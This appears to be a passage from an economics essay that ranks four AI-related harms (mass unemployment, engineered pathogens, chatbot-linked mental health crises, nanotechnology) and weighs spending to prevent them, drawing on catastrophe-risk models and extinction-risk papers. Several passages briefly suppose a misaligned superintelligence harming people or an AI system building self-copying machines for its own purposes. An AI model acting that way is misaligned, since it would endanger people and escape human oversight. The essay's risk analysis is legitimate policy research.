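The benefits add together because total welfare in the model depends on an effective discount rate, the rate at which the value of future consumption shrinks. Each type of catastrophe lowers this rate by a fixed amount, which gives future losses more weight, and averting it restores that amount. Costs multiply because each tax takes a share of what remains after the earlier ones.

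Suppose a society faces three catastrophes, X, Y and Z. Averting X has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while averting Y and averting Z each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. These numbers come from Martin and Pindyck, and the table shows the value of each policy.

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| Y only | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| X only | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
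| X, Y and Z | 3.2 / 2.34 | 1.37 |
| X and Y | 2.6 / 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 2.2 / 1.56 | 1.41 |

The best policy is to avert Y and Z and leave X alone, even though averting X has the largest benefit. A government that could avert only one catastrophe should choose X, and if it then added whichever project helped most, it would add Y and stop at 1.39. A government that deals with the worst threat first and then moves down its list can therefore end up with the wrong set. The safe method is to compare every combination, and four harms have 16.

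Under this rule, a society that has already decided to avert X should also avert Y only if *B*/*K* for Y is greater than 1 plus the benefit of averting X. A project whose cost exceeds its benefit is never worth doing. If η is 1, the ordinary test works and the government can judge each project separately.

Small catastrophes can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose a society faces many independent threats and would pay up to 2% of its consumption to avert any one of them, while averting each one costs 1.5%. With η at 2, it should avert only 17 of them. With η at 4, it should avert six, because each extra tax reduces welfare more.

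Few policies remove a risk completely, but halving a risk is worth more than half as much as removing it. In the model, halving the risk gives half of *B*. If people would pay 40% of their consumption to remove a risk and η is 2, *B* is 0.67. Half of that corresponds to a willingness to pay of 25%, which is more than half of the original 40%.

Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real threats, using rough guesses about their likelihood, size and cost. With η at 2, the best policy was to avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With η at 4, the best policy included climate catastrophe but no longer included bioterrorism or storms. Climate catastrophe was unlikely in any given year but very large, and higher risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses.

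They assumed that a bioterrorist attack would kill few people and do most of its damage by causing panic and disrupting trade, so we can learn little from their figures about the engineered pathogens that worry people in 2026. They mentioned nanotechnology among other possible catastrophes but left it out of the calculation.

### Turning deaths into lost consumption

A pandemic can kill many people without making the survivors much poorer, so a model that counts only consumption needs some way to include deaths. Setting a dead person's consumption at zero doesn't work, because their welfare, −1/*C*, would be infinitely negative. Setting a dead person's welfare at zero doesn't work either, because the formula gives every living person negative welfare, so dying would count as an improvement.

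In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck solve this with the value of a statistical life. They treat a death as equal to a fall in one living person's consumption to a fraction

ε = [1 + *s*(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η))

of its former level, where *s* is the value of a statistical life divided by lifetime consumption. With *s* at 7 and η at 2, ε is 1/8.

They then model a world that faces both pandemics and severe economic slumps. In their low-risk case, a pandemic strikes once every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population, which they estimate is roughly the share killed by the 1918 flu. People would permanently give up around 10% of their consumption to remove this threat. In the high-risk case, where pandemics are twice as frequent, they would give up 18%.

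A rough calculation shows where such large numbers come from. A 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 4% gives each person a 0.08% chance of dying from one each year. With η at 3, as in these cases, the model discounts future consumption at 8% a year, so a lifetime of consumption has a present value of about 12.5 years' consumption. The model values a life at seven times that, or 87.5 years' consumption, so avoiding a 0.08% chance of death is worth 7% of a year's consumption. The exact formula gives slightly less. The rest of the willingness to pay to avert pandemics, about a third of the total, comes from the threat of economic slumps.

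The 10% figure depends on the value placed on a life. If a life is worth only two or three times lifetime consumption, willingness to pay falls to between 4% and 9%, depending on risk aversion and on how common pandemics are. For the United States in 2018, that was $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year, compared with a budget of about $8 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Martin and Pindyck cite studies suggesting that society could greatly reduce the risk for far less than people would be willing to pay.

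This is a strong argument for spending more on pandemics in general, but a much weaker one about AI. The low-risk case would imply an average of more than six million deaths a year if it applied to the whole world, about 200 times the 30,000 that AI adds in the central forecast for engineered pathogens.

### Applying the rule to the four harms

The rule for choosing a set does not hold exactly when catastrophes kill people, because the dead and the living then have different levels of consumption, so Martin and Pindyck compare the welfare from each policy directly. The two methods give nearly the same result for harms as small as those AI adds in any one year, so the simpler rule works well enough for them.

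With η at 2, and with Martin and Pindyck's 2015 assumptions of 2% economic growth and a 2% preference for the present over the future, the benefit of removing a harm is

*B* = 0.035 × expected loss per person per year / *r*

The factor 0.035 converts life-satisfaction-years into consumption. It is 7 divided by 200, because one death means a loss of 200 life-satisfaction-years and is valued at seven times lifetime consumption. The effective discount rate, *r*, is 4% in a world without catastrophes. It falls to about 2.8% with six of the seven threats in the 2015 paper, excluding bioterrorism because it overlaps with engineered pathogens.

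The inputs for the AI harms are:

- Mass unemployment has a 1% chance each year, which is a guess, and costs 0.175 per person.
- Engineered pathogens add 30,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, and the United States suffers its proportional share.
- The smaller mental health crisis, with a 1% rise in suicides, is already happening and continues.

The last two columns give willingness to pay as a share of consumption. The first assumes that every other catastrophe remains a threat. The second assumes that the government averts the four larger threats worth averting and the other AI harms that pass the test.

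| Harm | Expected loss per person per year | If other threats remain | If the government averts the others worth averting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | 0.00175 | 0.22% | 0.16% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.00075 | 0.095% | 0.068% |
| Mental health crises | 0.00049 | 0.062% | 0.045% |

Suppose that preventing each harm costs 0.05% of consumption, or roughly $10 billion a year in the United States. This figure is made up and surely far too low for mass unemployment, but using the same cost for all three harms makes the effect of the rule easy to see. Each harm passes the ordinary test, since people would pay more than 0.05% of consumption to remove it. But the best policy prevents only unemployment and engineered pathogens. Once the government has averted these larger threats, society expects to be richer, and preventing the mental health crisis is worth only 0.045%.

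The rule makes little difference here except in close cases, because these harms are small compared with the economy. If preventing the mental health crisis cost 0.03% of consumption, it would belong in the set whatever else the government did. Interdependence would matter much more for harms that people would pay 10% or 20% of their consumption to avoid.

At the same cost, preventing a nanotechnology disaster that would kill 10% of humanity is worthwhile if the disaster's yearly probability is above about one in 36,500. If it would kill 1%, the threshold is ten times as high. Nobody can say whether the real probability is above or below either threshold.

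A single policy, such as slowing the development of the most capable AI systems, might reduce several of these risks at once. The model can treat harms that share a remedy as one catastrophe, adding up the benefits of averting them and counting the cost only once. Removing all three harms in the table would be worth about 0.27% of consumption, even after the government had averted the larger threats. The cost of slowing AI development would have to include any growth or medical progress lost as a result.

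### Which results are robust

Changing risk aversion affects how many of the harms are worth preventing but not their order, because the conversion through the value of a statistical life scales every benefit in the same proportion. The order by expected loss is much more sensitive to the probabilities. Engineered pathogens move ahead of mass unemployment if the yearly chance of mass unemployment is below 0.43%. They also move ahead if they kill 80,000 people a year on average, as the superforecasters' estimate implies, and AI accounts for nearly all of those deaths.

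The mental health crisis could have the largest expected loss. If it were ten times as large, its expected loss would be 0.0049 per person per year, nearly three times that of unemployment, because it would already be happening, whereas mass unemployment has a 1% chance each year. National suicide figures suggest that the United States probably hasn't had a crisis that large so far, but they would not reveal an increase in psychosis.

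The order by size is more stable. Under every estimate of the neutral point, extinction is worse than a pandemic that kills 1% of people. That pandemic is worse than five years of mass unemployment under most estimates, and mass unemployment is worse than even the larger mental health crisis. Choosing a high neutral point and counting the full effect on people who keep their jobs could make unemployment worse than the pandemic. The other gaps are too large for reasonable changes in those inputs to reverse the order.

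### What the model leaves out

Martin and Pindyck assume that everyone has the same consumption, which is a serious problem when modeling mass unemployment. Suppose AI raises the consumption of 95% of people by 10% and cuts that of the other 5% by 80%. Average consumption rises by 5.5%, so in a model that follows only the average, this is a bonanza that society would pay to bring about. But if we apply the same welfare formula to each person separately, with η = 2, total welfare is 11% worse. Starting from life satisfaction avoids this error, though it still gives a lost point the same weight whether the person losing it is rich or poor.

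The model also leaves out mental suffering. Welfare depends only on consumption and on being alive, so a woman who spends a year terrified of imaginary enemies loses no welfare in the model if her income stays the same. The mental health crisis is in the calculation only because its harm was first measured in life satisfaction for the simple sum. People seldom answer surveys during a psychotic episode, and those who do may not rate their lives as the scale assumes, so the 2 points for an episode could be badly wrong.

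Martin and Pindyck assume that catastrophes happen independently, whereas one breakthrough in AI could make all four harms more likely at once. Mass unemployment could also cause mental health crises, or leave a government with less money to fight a pandemic. Background risk would then be highest when each harm was most likely, and the calculation would understate the value of preventing any of them.

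Extinction doesn't fit the model because it cannot happen repeatedly, it leaves no survivors whose consumption could fall, and the value of a statistical life comes from choices about tiny risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models extinction by AI directly, estimates that a society facing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would give up at least 70% of its yearly consumption to remove that risk. The simple sum also gives extinction a large weight. A 10% risk is an expected loss of 20 life-satisfaction-years per person, more than 100 times the loss from mass unemployment that is certain to happen. But the sum includes only the years that people alive today would lose.

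## How ethics, uncertainty and preventability change the ranking

The simple sum's ranking of the four harms can change if we count future people, give priority to the worst off or consider how hard each harm is to prevent, even if the evidence about AI stays the same.

### People who do not exist yet

*The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, contrasts two views about future people. On the total view, what matters is total wellbeing, so extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing.

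Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time, each living 80 years at 5 points above the neutral point. That is 12,500 future lives for every person alive today. Extinction would then destroy five million life-satisfaction-years per living person instead of 200. A 10% risk of mass unemployment is as bad as a one in 11,000 risk of extinction in the simple sum, but only as bad as a one in 290 million risk on the total view.

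The total view therefore favours preventing harms that could kill everyone. Molecular nanotechnology rises most in the ranking, because self-copying machines might leave no survivors. Engineered pathogens rise less, since a pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Mass unemployment and mental health crises hardly move unless they damage society permanently. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, includes a slow route to such damage, in which people in an automated world lose their purpose, their social ties and eventually their power. If mass unemployment had even a one in 1,000 chance of permanently lowering future wellbeing by a tenth, that risk would far outweigh the unhappiness of the unemployed. Nobody can check such a number, so the total view makes the ranking depend on guesses about the very distant future.

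Discounting future lives would limit this effect, but ordinary rates have strange results. At 5% a year, one life today counts for as much as 39 billion lives in 500 years. A threat of extinction also raises the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that it makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to prevent it. If people discount at 2% a year and then face a 1% yearly chance of extinction, their effective rate rises to 3%, and the value of a permanent benefit falls by a third. In Martin and Pindyck's model, by contrast, other catastrophes make people poorer, which raises the value of averting any one of them.

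Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify much more spending without settling the dispute about future people. They propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. In their judgement, these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range they use, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today.

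The weakest part of this argument is the 0.1-point cut, which no data support. If the true cut were below about 0.06 points, the measures would cost more than they are worth. The other inputs are cautious, though. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Pandemic defences account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in Shulman and Thornley's itemised budget, so their argument mostly supports spending on pathogens. They expect the total view to change policy less than it changes the ranking, because many of the best ways to prevent extinction also save people alive today, and further spending achieves much less. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception, since they would do little for most people now. But if each American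 were willing to pay $5 a year for them on moral grounds, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

### Priority to the worst off

Many people think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. It raises mass unemployment and mental illness in the ranking because the people who suffer from them are often already miserable or become so.

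If a point of life satisfaction counts double when an unemployed person loses it and triple when a person in psychosis does, the loss from mass unemployment rises from 0.175 to 0.35 per person. The pandemic that kills 1% of people would then need a 17.5% chance of happening, instead of 9%, to match mass unemployment that was certain to happen. The loss from the larger mental health crisis rises from 0.024 to about 0.044. These weights are only illustrations, and the one for unemployment may be too high for AI, which mainly threatens office workers, many of whom are better off than average before they lose their jobs.

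Giving priority to the worse off can also favour preventing pandemics, if we measure how badly off people are over their whole lives rather than at a particular time. Someone who dies at 40 instead of 80 loses half a lifetime of wellbeing, while someone who spends five years out of work and then recovers loses less than 1% of it. By this measure, victims of an engineered pathogen who die young are among the worst off. Severe mental illness ranks higher on either measure, because it often starts early in adult life and can last for decades.

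### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a "dismal theorem" about catastrophes, using climate change as his main example. It applies to losses with a fat tail, meaning that their probability falls slowly as they get larger. Under some standard assumptions about welfare, a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite.

The welfare formula −1/*C* shows how this happens. Consuming a tenth of today's level gives a welfare of −10, and consuming a hundredth gives −100. If the fall to a tenth has a one in 100 chance, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely than the one before, every step adds 0.1 to the expected loss and the total grows without limit. If each step were 100 times less likely, the total would stop at about 0.11. Weitzman argued that a few observations can't rule out the first pattern, and there are no observations for self-copying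 machines.

This argument lets almost any scenario dominate the ranking. Anyone seeking money to prevent a particular disaster would only have to describe a large enough loss. If two disasters both had infinite expected losses, the theorem would give no reason to spend on one rather than the other. The infinite loss also depends on assuming that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, but the loss per person is limited because people can die only once. In the simple sum, extinction costs 200 life-satisfaction-years per person, so a one in a million chance of it is about a thousandth as bad as certain mass unemployment. With that limit, fat tails make nanotechnology worth considering but don't automatically put it first. On the total view, the limit is so high that it does little to stop tiny chances of extinction from dominating.

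A society might also dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. For such cases, Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* suggests choosing the action that does best under the worst plausible probability. For self-copying machines, the sceptic described earlier gave 0.02% and the believer gave 22%. This rule would use 22%, which would rank nanotechnology far above the other three harms if the machines would kill everyone.

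This rule gives the highest priority to whatever people know least about, so careful research that lowered the upper estimate would move nanotechnology down again. That is a good reason to fund the research. Cheap studies of mechanosynthesis error rates, or of whether AI-designed molecular machines work at the first attempt, could change the ranking more than a large defence programme that nobody knows how to design.

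### What spending can prevent

Spending on the harm with the largest expected loss can be a bad use of money if the spending does little to reduce it. Stanford economist Charles Jones models this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts by supposing that AI gives each person a 1% risk of death and that a life is worth $10 million. Removing the risk is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's US output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

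The sum assumes that the money removes the whole risk. In the full model, the risk after spending an amount *x* per person is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−*kx*)

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *k* measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove up to half of it, and spending a year's output would remove a quarter of it.

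Jones calculates that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if one future generation counts as well. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. Spending at least 1% of output was best in 65.1% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output across all the simulations.

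These percentages look too high, because the baseline fails the cost-benefit calculation that Jones starts with. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It cuts the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to count ten years of spending as a single year's cost. When all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety, and the best policy is to spend nothing.

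The claim that spending at least 1% of output is usually justified therefore holds only if the money is more effective than Jones assumes. In the baseline, it would have to be about two and a half times as effective for even the first dollar to be worthwhile. It quite possibly is, since Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, and the first projects in a neglected field are often the best, but nobody has measured it. Lashkari objects that we know less about what the money would buy than we did during the Covid pandemic, and that surveys of AI experts, a main source for estimates of the risk, may be biased.

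For each of the four harms, we can calculate what a programme would have to achieve to be worth its cost. In the table, we value preventing a death at $10 million and a life-satisfaction-year at $50,000, which is $10 million divided by 200. The cost of disease monitoring comes from Shulman and Thornley, and the other costs are invented.

| Harm | Possible programme | Yearly cost | What it would have to achieve |
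|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Monitoring US water and sewage for new diseases | $12 billion | Prevent a tenth of US deaths from a pandemic like Covid, if one comes each century |
| Mass unemployment | Preparing retraining and income support in advance | $10 billion | Cut the expected US loss by a third, if the yearly risk is 1% |
| Mental health crises | Making chatbots safer for people in crisis | $100 million | Prevent ten deaths a year |
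| Molecular nanotechnology | Research and monitoring | $10 million | Cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of Americans by one in 34 million |

Mental health crises rank last of the three AI harms in the central calculation of expected loss, but an extra dollar spent on preventing them may do the most good. If chatbots raised suicides worldwide by 1%, preventing ten deaths would mean averting about one in 700 of the extra deaths. A company can also change its chatbot for more than a billion users at once. If chatbots aren't causing suicides, though, safer replies will achieve much less, and clumsy safeguards could do harm.

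The monitoring network looks good because it would also detect natural pandemics. To justify its cost only by preventing the American deaths that AI adds in the central forecast, it would have to prevent nearly all of them.

A government can wait to spend most of the money on mass unemployment until people start losing their jobs, because it can replace their income afterwards. It can't do anything comparable for people who have died. Preparing the payment system in advance still makes sense, and costs much less than running it. The target for nanotechnology, cutting the yearly risk by one in 34 million, looks easy only because the possible loss is so large. Nobody could tell whether a programme had met that target or had done nothing.

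### What slowing AI would cost

Slowing the development of AI could reduce all four harms, but people would miss its benefits or wait longer for them. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. In his model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The table gives the highest risk at which going ahead still increases expected welfare.

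| Risk aversion (η) | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When η is above 1, extra wealth soon adds very little to welfare. At an η of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives are worth much more, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they have reason to accept larger risks than rich people.

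Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI only raises growth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since future people have the most to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. Most people would find a 90% risk of extinction absurd. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, though many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

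*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a much lower limit. In its baseline, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and η is 1.5. A planner acting for everyone would then go ahead with AI only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. The limit rises to about 45% if η is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if η is 2. In the baseline, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years later.

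The limit of 0.28% depends heavily on the value of life in the model. Growiec and Prettner set the value of being alive at zero when consumption falls to a bare minimum. Their published results fit a present level of consumption about 47,000 times that minimum, as if people could survive on roughly a dollar a year. In the baseline, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses six, based on US policy. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. Growiec and Prettner urge caution because η describes how people feel about changes in their own consumption and may have little bearing on how humanity should treat extinction.

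*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes Jones for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. It also cites research in which faster technological progress lowers the total risk by bringing safety measures sooner.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die. He finds that, if only existing people count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that giving priority to the worst off favours developing superintelligence even sooner. He warns in the online version that the analysis leaves out the aim of minimising extinction risk for its own sake. Its conclusion therefore shouldn't persuade anyone who holds the total view, which also counts possible future people.

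All these models compare having advanced AI with not having it, but most defences against pathogens and chatbot harms don't require giving it up. A company can refuse dangerous biology requests or improve its replies to suicidal users and still release its AI model. These remedies therefore sacrifice much less of AI's benefits than a general slowdown would. The sacrifice is greatest when the danger is an AI system that might design self-copying machines for its own purposes, because waiting may be the only reliable defence. Slowing automation to limit mass unemployment would also delay the extra output that could pay the people who lose their jobs.

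### When one harm makes another worse

Mass unemployment would probably cause far more mental illness than chatbots do. Paul and Moser found that psychological problems are more common among unemployed people than among people in work. If job loss causes only half of that gap, 17 million more unemployed Americans would mean about 1.5 million more people with such problems. The larger mental health crisis in the welfare model has 340,000 extra episodes a year, though those episodes are more severe on average. This is a reason to treat preventing or cushioning unemployment as mental health policy. But adding the 1.5 million cases to the estimated harm from unemployment would double-count much of their distress, which the fall in life satisfaction already includes.

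The link between joblessness and pandemics is more speculative. A government that had lost much of its tax revenue might cut disease monitoring, and people who felt abandoned might ignore health advice. If this raised the chance that defences fail from 25% to 35%, expected pandemic deaths would rise by 40%. If a pandemic like Covid kills 1.2 million Americans once a century, the average is 12,000 deaths a year, and a 40% rise adds 4,800. At 200 life-satisfaction-years each, those deaths would add about 8% to the direct harm of mass unemployment. The pathogen deaths that AI adds would increase that harm by less than 1%. This link would therefore rarely change the ranking, unless engineered pandemics were much larger than Covid.

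One safeguard can also protect against several threats. Sewage monitoring could detect a natural virus, an engineered one or mirror bacteria, and stricter checks on who uses the most capable AI models could prevent both cyberattacks and biological attacks. But two safeguards against the same harm may reduce the risk by less than the sum of their separate effects. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which a pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either one alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25 points.

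### Spreading money or concentrating it

The main argument for dividing money among several harms is that each additional dollar spent on the same harm tends to prevent less of it. Suppose the first billion dollars spent on pathogens prevents 1,000 deaths, the second 500 and the third 250, while the first billion spent on chatbot safety prevents 400. A government with three billion dollars should spend two on pathogens and one on chatbot safety, which would prevent 1,900 deaths, compared with 1,750 if it spent everything on pathogens.

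Uncertainty can strengthen the case for a portfolio of measures against several dangers. A government that doesn't know whether the total view is right, or whether mass unemployment has a 2% or a 20% chance of happening, may not want to rely on one answer. It is also accountable to voters who disagree about ethics, and they are more likely to keep supporting a broad programme than one aimed at a single danger.

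In the same example, a donor with one billion dollars would prevent 1,000 deaths by spending all of it on pathogens. Splitting it equally might prevent fewer, particularly if half a monitoring network detects much less than half the outbreaks. Some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size, and expertise takes years to build. Uncertainty alone doesn't require a small donor to diversify, because other people are already funding other causes. The donor can give the whole sum to a cause those funders have neglected.
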